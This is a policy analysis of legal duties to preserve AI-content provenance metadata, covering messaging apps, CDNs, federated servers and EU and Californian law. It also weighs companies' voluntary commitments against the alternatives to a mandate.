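Encryption doesn't stop an app from preserving provenance, because the app handles the picture before encrypting it. In a blog post complaining about Signal's treatment of photographs, Paul (2021) explains that the app recompresses them on the sender's own device. In outline:

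1. The sender picks a photograph. The app makes a smaller copy and usually leaves out the metadata.
2. The app encrypts the copy so that only the people in the chat can open it.
3. The company's server passes on the encrypted file without being able to read it.
4. The recipient's app decrypts and displays the picture.

Any loss happens in step 1, on a phone that already has access to the unencrypted file. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), a guide for people who send evidence to investigators, calls it "incredibly simple" to share pictures on WhatsApp with their metadata intact. The usual method is to attach the picture as a document, so that the app encrypts the original file.

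An app that wanted to preserve provenance in ordinary photo messages would have three options. It could send the original file, which uses more data and passes on any GPS coordinates. It could attach the old manifest to the smaller copy, in which case the recipient's app could check OpenAI's signature on the picture of the collapsed bridge, but the hard binding wouldn't match. Or it could sign a new manifest for the copy, which would give the recipient a valid record to pass on.

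Signing is difficult for an app like Signal, whose code is public. Anyone can build a modified version, and a key stored inside the app wouldn't stay secret for long. Whoever extracted it could sign false statements in Signal's name. Signal could instead keep the key on its server, which could sign without access to the picture because it needs only the manifest's claim. But Signal would be vouching for a resize it couldn't check. It could require each phone to prove that it was running the official app before the server signed, but this would exclude people who build their own versions.

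Many Signal users also want the metadata removed. Some send photographs to themselves on Signal to remove it before posting them elsewhere. An AI manifest can be sensitive too, since OpenAI may be able to match the manifest's unique identifier to an account. An activist who makes a satirical poster with ChatGPT has a good reason not to send that identifier to a group of 300 people.

Paul has the opposite complaint. He points out that someone might be sending evidence to a lawyer, and wants the app to let people opt out of sending an altered file. Both complaints support giving the sender a choice. A law could require messaging apps to offer a "keep provenance" option and leave the default to the app. Deceptive senders wouldn't use it, but the recipient of a private message usually knows who sent it and can ask where the picture came from. Asking helps less when people have forwarded the picture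 many times, because the latest sender may know no more than the recipient.

A duty to find and label AI pictures in private chats would be much more intrusive than a duty to keep a manifest. The app would have to inspect every incoming picture on the phone, and users would reasonably worry that a government might later ask the app to look for other things. Such a duty might also conflict with the ban on general monitoring in the EU's DSA. Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* shows that the ban covers information that services "transmit or store", so it isn't limited to public platforms.

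### Muffett's critique of the Californian draft

The best-known technical criticism of a preservation duty for messaging is *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn’t work*, by the security engineer Alec Muffett. He gave a D minus to a 2025 draft of California's AB 853, which covered any large "messaging platform". He thought the draft would bring back something like digital rights management, which is technology that stops people from copying or changing files on their own devices, because apps would need secret keys to record each resize and would have to hide those keys from their users.

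Several of his objections no longer apply to the law as enacted.

| Muffett's objection | Law from January 1, 2027 | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| It would make Signal break the law | Covers only messaging platforms that let users send content to more than 100 people at once | Quite possibly |
| Apps would have to obtain signing keys | Bans stripping but doesn't require a new signature | Mostly not |
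| Nobody can tell what "retain" means in an encrypted app | No ban on retaining personal data | No |
| It would spread technical data that can identify people in combination | Protects system data only if it can't reasonably be associated with a user, but protects signatures without that limit | Partly |
| It would burden open-source services such as Mastodon | Covers only platforms with more than two million monthly users | Probably not for individual servers |
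| Cropped screenshots would break the chain anyway | Doesn't cover screenshots that users take | Yes, though a watermark may survive |

Signal allows groups of up to 1,000 people, so it seems to meet the definition of a "mass messaging platform" that CalMatters reproduces. The definition classifies the whole platform rather than each message, so the ban on stripping provenance data arguably covers even a picture sent to one friend. Signal's developers know that the app drops metadata, and keeping it is technically feasible. Signal could argue that it isn't "public-facing", which is reasonable for private groups. It could also argue that the stripping happens on the user's phone, but that argument is weaker because Signal wrote the code.

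The comparison with digital rights management is less convincing for the enacted law, because California's ban binds platforms and leaves users free to delete metadata from their own files. An app could also arguably comply by copying the old manifest without signing anything. The comparison would be fair if lawmakers required a valid new signature from every messaging app, because each app would then have to be secured against its own user, as described above.

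Muffett would also rather authenticate genuine media than label fakes, because there are so many more fakes. But a camera's signature needs to survive too, so this isn't really an argument for letting services strip provenance. He replies that it is enough if someone can check the original when necessary. That works for a newspaper's photograph, but a person looking at a stripped copy may not know where to find the original.

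### Private chats and public channels

A law can treat an app's private chats and public broadcasts separately. WhatsApp offers both, and its Channels feature lets an organisation or celebrity post updates to anyone who follows. The European Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform under the DSA on January 26, 2026, because of Channels, according to its *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), which calls WhatsApp a "hybrid service". Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026) reports that Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, above the 45 million threshold, and that the decision doesn't affect the messaging service.

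The EU distinguishes public dissemination from private communication by whether the audience is open. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* gives the DSA's definition of "dissemination to the public" as making information available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties" at the request of the person who provided it. A channel can gain a million followers without its owner approving any of them, unlike a family chat, which has a fixed membership controlled by its members.

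| Where someone posts the bridge picture | EU: open audience? | California: more than 100 people at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat between two friends | No | No, but the platform's other features may bring it within the law |
| Private group of 300 colleagues | Probably not | Yes |
| Public channel with 80 followers | Yes | Not by itself |
| Public channel with two million followers | Yes | Yes |

The EU's test suits provenance better. The 300 colleagues can ask the sender about the picture, and some of them may need protection from an employer. Followers of a channel usually can't ask, and a small channel can grow quickly. WhatsApp also doesn't encrypt Channels end to end by default, so Meta can process those pictures on its servers and sign new manifests with a key that stays there, which avoids the difficulties with Signal's public code.

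The boundary between public and private messaging isn't perfect. A group whose invitation link is on a public website is effectively public, and a law should treat it that way. People also forward pictures from public channels into private chats. If the app forwarded the same file without recompressing it, the manifest would survive, and nobody would have to monitor the chat.

### Who should answer for a CDN's settings?

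Cloudflare and Fastly leave preservation off unless the customer, usually a website, turns it on. A lawmaker could therefore require customers to turn it on, require delivery networks to turn it on by default, or both.

A delivery network's customer is a logical place to put the duty, because the customer publishes the picture and knows whether it needs to protect a source. This could work for a large newspaper or social platform. But most people who run a website have never heard of a provenance manifest, and a regulator can't sensibly pursue every small business over its image settings.

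A rule about defaults would affect the bakery's site without requiring the bakery to do anything. Suppose a CDN has 100,000 customers, each with one site, and 3% of them change the setting. At most 3,000 sites would preserve provenance if preservation were off by default, compared with at least 97,000 if it were on. The CDN would still need the exceptions for thumbnails and personal data, and it should probably warn existing customers before changing a setting that makes their pages larger.

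If the law relied on the default alone, a big platform could switch it off. Combining the duties solves this. The CDN would have to offer preservation and turn it on by default, and a website large enough to fall under the general duty would be responsible for turning it off. The CDN wouldn't be responsible for a customer's choice unless it had designed its settings to push customers towards stripping provenance signals. California arguably has the second duty, because a large platform may be responsible for what its CDN serves, but it has no rule about defaults.

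### Does a cache lose its legal protection by stripping metadata?

The DSA limits the liability of two kinds of service that mainly pass information along. Under Article 4, a "mere conduit", such as a broadband provider, isn't liable for what it transmits if it doesn't start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the information. Article 5 covers "caching" services, which automatically keep temporary copies to make delivery faster or more secure. The provider must meet five conditions, including that it "does not modify the information". The DSA's recitals give CDNs as an example of caching.

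A CDN that strips a manifest changes the file, but maybe not in the sense the article means. Recital 21, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, allows "manipulations of a technical nature" during transmission as long as they don't alter the integrity of the information.

Stripping is arguably a modification because the manifest is part of what the customer supplied. Removing it deletes statements that a reader could have checked. It also damages integrity in the engineering sense, since the manifest exists to show whether the file has changed.

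But the recitals also list "content adaptation proxies" among caching services. These servers reshape content for different devices, so lawmakers evidently didn't think that all such processing disqualified a cache. Ordinary compression also leaves the picture looking the same, and the customer who supplied the picture chose the setting. A court would therefore probably accept such compression, but it might hesitate if the CDN removed manifests against a customer's instructions.

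The answer matters little at present. Losing Article 5's protection only exposes a CDN to claims that the content itself was unlawful; it doesn't make the CDN liable for stripping manifests. Such claims are unlikely over an innocent photograph, so Article 5 gives CDNs a slight reason to leave manifests alone but no duty to do so.

The no-modification condition could discourage a careful CDN from signing a new manifest, because doing so adds the CDN's own statement to the file, which looks more like a modification than dropping a few fields does. A statutory duty would remove most of this worry because Article 7 protects legal compliance. A company that stores customers' originals for long periods is a host, so the rules for hosts apply to it instead.

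If a messaging app shrinks a photograph before sending it, the server passes on exactly what it received. The company could then say that it transmitted the information unmodified, although its own app had already modified it.

Another condition in Article 5 is that a cache must not interfere with the lawful use of widely recognised technology for collecting data on how information is used, such as a page-view counter. The EU could add a similar condition for provenance signals with a short amendment. But the American experience with "standard technical measures" suggests that a condition attached to a liability shield achieves little when the service doesn't expect to need the shield.

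### Small and federated services

Mastodon is a "federated" social network, meaning that it is made up of thousands of independent servers, many run by volunteers, that exchange posts. When someone posts the bridge picture, other servers whose members follow that person typically fetch their own copies, so one post can end up on hundreds of machines with different owners.

If each server had to carry the record forward with a trusted signature, each owner would need a certificate from a recognised authority, a safe place for the signing key, and a plan in case it was stolen. A volunteer who runs a server for 200 friends is unlikely to manage this well. Guarding the key may be harder than paying for the certificate. A self-signed certificate is free, but checking tools will report it as untrusted. Thousands of badly guarded trusted keys would make forged manifests easier to produce, which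 could leave viewers worse off than if small servers signed nothing.

Lighter duties require far less storage. Suppose 500 servers each keep a copy of a picture. The original is 3 MB, the usual reduced copy is 300 KB and the manifest is 40 KB.

| What each server keeps | Total across 500 servers |
|---|---|
| Reduced copy without a manifest | 150 MB |
| Reduced copy with the old manifest | 170 MB |
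| Original file with its manifest | 1.5 GB |

Copying the manifest adds about 13% to storage, while keeping originals multiplies it by ten. The copied manifest won't match the reduced picture, but an investigator can still read the manifest. A better option is for the first server to make and sign one reduced copy, which the others could store unchanged. Only one server owner in 500 would then need a key, and servers without a key could copy the manifest instead.

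Exempting small services entirely is simpler, but it leaves a gap that may be out of proportion to their share of users. If a small forum strips the manifest from a picture first posted there, Instagram has no manifest to preserve when the picture reaches it. The exemption also covers both volunteers, some of whom would happily keep provenance if their software did it for them, and the owners of fringe sites, some of whom want to spread fakes. Requiring a trusted signature would burden the volunteers but have little effect on the fringe sites, which would ignore it.

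### User thresholds or duties on software makers?

Most laws and bills on this subject set a size limit. California's is two million monthly users, India's heavier duties start at five million registered users, and the DSA's start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user threshold is easy to understand and reaches the companies that can afford engineers, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much money a service has. Signal is a nonprofit with many millions of users, while a company that sells stock photographs to businesses may be rich and have few. The US COPIED Act would cover services with either enough users or enough revenue, which would include both of these. A law that covered only services with enough users and enough revenue would exempt most nonprofits.

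Since SB 1000, California's rules on marking AI content have had a minimum size for platforms but none for AI companies. Even a tiny public image generator has to mark its output, while a forum with 1.9 million monthly users may still strip the marks. SB 1000 does let small AI companies meet the duty to provide a checking tool by directing people to somebody else's, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A preservation law could similarly let small platforms use a shared signing service.

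The alternative is to regulate the software. Few small services write their own image encoder. Most use free libraries, whose defaults vary. ImageMagick keeps embedded metadata by default, while Sharp, a popular library for web servers, drops it. If Sharp's developers changed that default, many websites would start keeping metadata after their next update without their owners doing anything else.

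Forum software works similarly. In *Image metadata stripping*, Heggen (2017) directs users of Discourse, which many online communities run, to a discussion of a site setting that strips image metadata. The same support site lists a later bug report that turning the setting off preserved metadata in PNGs but not in JPEGs. A forum owner who had chosen to keep metadata would still have lost it from JPEGs, and only a change to the software could fix that.

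California already places some duties this far upstream. Starting in January 2027, under the 2025 law that AGORA reproduces, a website that hosts AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that doesn't add the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must embed provenance data by default where technically feasible, and give users a choice. A rule for image software could follow the same pattern.

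The duty would have to treat free software carefully. Unpaid volunteers in many countries maintain some of these libraries, and the threat of fines might lead them to stop. An image library also can't distinguish a news photograph from a passport scan, so copying all metadata by default would spread home addresses along with manifests. A library can copy an existing manifest but can't sign a new one unless the website supplies a key.

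A binding duty therefore makes more sense for companies that sell image processing, including CDNs, than for volunteers who give code away. Governments could instead fund changes to free libraries, starting with a default that copies the AI statement but leaves out names and locations. The owner of a fringe site could still undo that default, just as they could ignore a law that covered services of every size.

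## Would voluntary adoption make a legal duty unnecessary?

Voluntary adoption probably won't be enough, because most large platforms have promised to label AI content but have said little about keeping provenance signals in the files they serve. Labelling has improved since 2024, but much of the improvement came as transparency laws approached, so it is hard to know what companies would have done without them.

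### What companies promised and what they did

Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) on February 16, 2024. They agreed to work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI media. They also agreed to try to detect deceptive election content on their platforms, which "might include" reading identifiers added by other companies' tools. The accord does not require platforms to leave those identifiers in the file, so a platform could read them, remove them and still meet its commitments. The commitments ran only through 2024.

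Even these modest promises are hard to check, because the accord provided for no audits and no agreed measures of success. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, examines what the 27 eventual signatories reported about their progress. The researchers had to rely on the companies' own claims. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to the companies, 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent a report to the accord's website, and 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments. In June 2026, Verified Voting was still asking companies, in its *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026), to commit to the accord for future elections.

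Companies also made promises of their own, several of which Indicator and The Washington Post collected for their tests.

| Company | What it promised | What it has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2024: help people know when realistic content comes from AI | Labels many AI posts; still strips most signals from Reels |
| TikTok | May 2024: read Content Credentials, and attach its own to downloads | Does both, but strips most original signals |
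| LinkedIn | 2024: use Content Credentials to label AI video | Labels most AI test posts; shows an icon beside images that have lost their manifests |
| Google | September 2024: help people understand how content was made and changed | Labels some AI videos on YouTube automatically; strips most original signals |
| Pinterest | April 2025: use Content Credentials to label AI images | Labels most AI test posts; stripped the credentials from a test video |
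| X | February 2024: the Munich accord only | Was testing automatic labels in November 2026; strips most signals from images |

TikTok made the clearest promise about files. In *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024), it promised to attach credentials that "remain on content when downloaded", so that other platforms could label the content too. TikTok has kept that promise, but it never promised to preserve provenance records attached by others, and it mostly doesn't preserve them.

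Membership of C2PA is a poor guide to what a company does. Meta joined the steering committee in 2024, yet Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta's AI website didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to its images and videos. Twitter was a member until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in the AI Incident Database. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, and C2PA (2026) announced then that TikTok had labelled over three billion pieces of content as AI-generated.

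Large totals like that don't show how much AI content a platform missed. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) has the same gap, but it does report how people responded to labels. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram users saw its "AI info" labels more than a trillion times and tapped or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times. That is roughly one action for every 17,000 views, so users almost always saw only the label's wording.

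Meta has since become stricter with people who post. According to an earlier Meta help page, users didn't have to label images, so someone could have posted the picture of the collapsed bridge without mentioning AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, reports that Facebook will now stop recommending realistic AI posts if Meta detects the AI and the creator hasn't disclosed it. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose face limits on their whole profile. This should produce more labels, but it also gives creators who don't want to disclose a new reason to strip the signals before uploading.

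The period before October 2025 is the fairest test of voluntary action, because California hadn't yet passed its ban on stripping provenance data and the EU's marking rules were still at least ten months away. The test is imperfect because the EU had already adopted the AI Act. At the end of that period, The Washington Post uploaded a video with credentials to eight platforms, and all eight stripped them.

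### Who pays and who gains

The economic case for a duty is that a platform pays to preserve signals while others get most of the benefit. Suppose preserving signals would cost each of five platforms $1 million a year. Each platform gains $300,000 a year for every platform that preserves signals, including itself, because better signals make labelling and moderation cheaper.

If all five platforms preserve signals, each gains $1.5 million, pays $1 million and ends up $500,000 ahead. But a platform that stops while the other four continue saves $1 million and loses only $300,000, so it ends up $1.2 million ahead. Every platform has the same incentive to stop, and if they all do, they all get nothing. A rule that bound all five would leave each of them better off than if they all stopped, even before counting the benefit to viewers.

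The numbers are invented, and the real incentive is probably weaker, because a platform can read a signal for its own use before stripping it. TikTok's response to lost labels fits this pattern. In *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), TikTok acknowledged that labels can disappear when people edit a video or upload it again. It began testing an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read, and planned to add it to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials and to the output of its own AI tools. The watermark helps TikTok when someone uploads a video there again, but YouTube and fact-checkers can't use it.

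Voluntary preservation is harder to start when content passes through several services. If two of the three services that handle a picture strip its provenance signals, the viewer won't receive them even if the third preserves everything it gets. The first company to act therefore gains the least. Voluntary preservation might last once nearly every service had adopted it, because a service that still stripped signals would stand out, but adoption could stall long before then.

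Stripping also wastes money that the law makes AI companies spend. In a text in California Senate papers, OpenAI wrote that platforms, creators and "intermediate handlers" need to help retain metadata. Google, Meta and Microsoft own both AI tools and platforms, so they have more reason than most to protect their own marks. However, Google and Meta have often failed even to label their own tools' output.

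### The case against a mandate

Critics of a mandate can point out that the main standard is still changing. A statute that named version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) launched in February, would have been out of date within months. Lawmakers can avoid this by referring to widely adopted specifications, as California does, but that wording still favours whatever is popular now. A platform that must keep C2PA data has little reason to support a better format until many other companies have adopted it. OpenAI made a related point about the EU's Code of Practice, which it wants regulators to base on methods that work in practice and to apply flexibly.

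A mandate could also favour the companies that control certificates. Lynch and Hanna, writing for Google in September 2025, noted that a mobile app could earn C2PA's highest security rating only on Android. Google develops Android and has a seat on C2PA's steering committee. There may be good technical reasons for the restriction, but a law that put special weight on top-rated signatures would have given Google an advantage over Apple. This objection applies mainly to a duty to sign new manifests, because a platform doesn't need a certificate to preserve an existing one.

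No platform seems to have published an estimate of what preservation would cost it. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. IPTC promotes the technology, so Quinn has an interest in saying this, but Fastly offers preservation at no extra charge, which suggests that the cost is modest for images. The benefits are just as poorly measured, since nobody has shown how many fewer people a fake deceives when its signals survive. A lawmaker who acts now is guessing at both the costs and the benefits, which is a good reason to begin with still images and review the results before adding video.

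Insurance Thought Leadership's *A Hidden Issue in New AI Laws* (2026), a trade opinion piece, accepts that a mark is useful only to the extent that it survives. But it opposes further legislation, arguing that a law can't make marks durable just by requiring it. That is a fair point about live streams. For images, engineers have already built the tools, but many services leave them switched off.

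Preserved signals can also mislead, as Meta's "Made with AI" label did. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), creators can usually correct an automatic label, but not if the file's C2PA metadata indicates that AI made all of it. If an editing program wrote that metadata by mistake, the creator couldn't remove the label, and a preservation duty would carry the mistake to the next platform. Any such duty needs a way for people to correct inaccurate metadata.

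### Where the interested parties stand

AI companies mostly want other firms to cooperate but do not ask for a law. Besides OpenAI's appeal to intermediaries, Google's *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* encourages more services and hardware makers to consider adopting Content Credentials.

**Platforms** opposed California's ban through their trade groups, and some would prefer that other companies authenticate content. Briefly's *Instagram chief* quotes Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, predicting that platforms will get worse at identifying AI content as the content improves. He suggests that camera makers could sign pictures at capture and create a "chain of custody". Instagram would be part of that chain, so his proposal works only if Instagram's encoder stops stripping the signatures.

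Camera makers would gain from a legal duty on platforms to preserve signatures because it would protect a feature they sell. Google's Pixel 10 adds credentials to every photo from its camera app. Sony was already on C2PA's steering committee when Meta joined, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee*. Neither company seems to have taken a public position on such a duty.

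News organisations want platforms to respect publishers' credentials, but they also want to remove sensitive records from their own files before publication. IPTC's advice to strip and re-sign pictures reflects both aims. Photographers have sued over lost credit lines and complained about AI labels on lightly edited pictures, so they have reason to support preserving the full record and to distrust a simple "AI" flag.

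Civil liberties and human rights groups disagree. The advocacy group Free Press dismissed the Munich accord as empty promises on the day companies signed it (*Big Tech's Voluntary Accord*, 2024). WITNESS (2026) wants the next version of the EU's Code to make provenance mandatory, with privacy protections, and defends a "right to remain unverified". The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed California's first flat ban unless lawmakers amended it. Masnick (2026), of the technology site Techdirt, worries that mandates could expose anonymous sources. He also argues that a yes-or-no AI label doesn't distinguish deceptive uses from legitimate ones, such as help for people writing in a second language.

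David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has a stake in the law that replaces those commitments, but the companies' record on preserving files gives him a strong case.

### Alternatives to a mandate

| Alternative | What it would achieve | What it would leave undone |
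|---|---|---|
| Services disclose what they strip | Regulators, journalists and business customers could compare services | Services could go on stripping |
| Preservation by default, with an opt-out | Signals would survive on sites whose owners never change a setting | Large services could opt out |
| Conditions on public contracts and advertising | Services would have a commercial reason to preserve signals | Services that don't depend on either kind of income |
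| Safe harbour for services that preserve signals | Services could pass on a record without fear of liability for its errors | Services that have no such fear |
| Watermarks that survive processing | AI marks would often last without any help from intermediaries | Edit histories and proof that genuine photographs are genuine |

Disclosure would have to be compulsory and use a fixed measure, such as the share of files arriving with a valid manifest that still have one when delivered. The Munich signatories promised transparency but then chose for themselves what to report. The Brennan Center suggests that companies in any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, told Indicator that firms should identify specific technical obstacles so that others can help solve them. Disclosure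 would probably influence CDNs more than social networks, because a business can change its CDN fairly easily, while few people would leave Instagram over metadata.

An opt-out works for a bakery's website, as the previous section explained, but letting a social platform opt out of preserving its users' provenance signals would hardly differ from the current voluntary system.

Governments could use their own spending to encourage companies to preserve provenance signals. Government Communications (2026), in *Content Credentials*, announced in October that the UK government was trialling credentials on some official content. A government that signs its flood warnings could refuse to buy advertising or web hosting from companies that strip the signatures. Platforms do listen to advertisers. Hutchinson reports that X previewed its new AI labels at a brand safety conference in New York, and Meta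 labels advertising images made with other companies' AI tools. But a platform could satisfy a narrow contract by preserving signals in official posts and advertisements while stripping them from everyone else's pictures.

A safe harbour would add little in the United States, where Section 230 already protects platforms from most claims over what users post. US copyright law offers protection to hosts that accommodate "standard technical measures", but this never produced a standard. A safe harbour is more promising in the EU, where a careful host might worry that signing a new manifest counts as making a statement of its own. A law could protect hosts that check the incoming signature, pass the record on unchanged and accurately describe their own processing.

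Watermarks are the most serious alternative because they already work at scale. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google has put them on more than 100 billion images and videos, and OpenAI now uses Google's system for images and audio. People still have to check in several places, because OpenAI warns that its checker doesn't detect content from other companies' models. The European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight reports that internet users have built tools that they say remove Google's watermark. A surviving AI watermark could show that the picture of the collapsed bridge is fake, but it couldn't help the engineer prove that her photograph of real cracks came from a camera.
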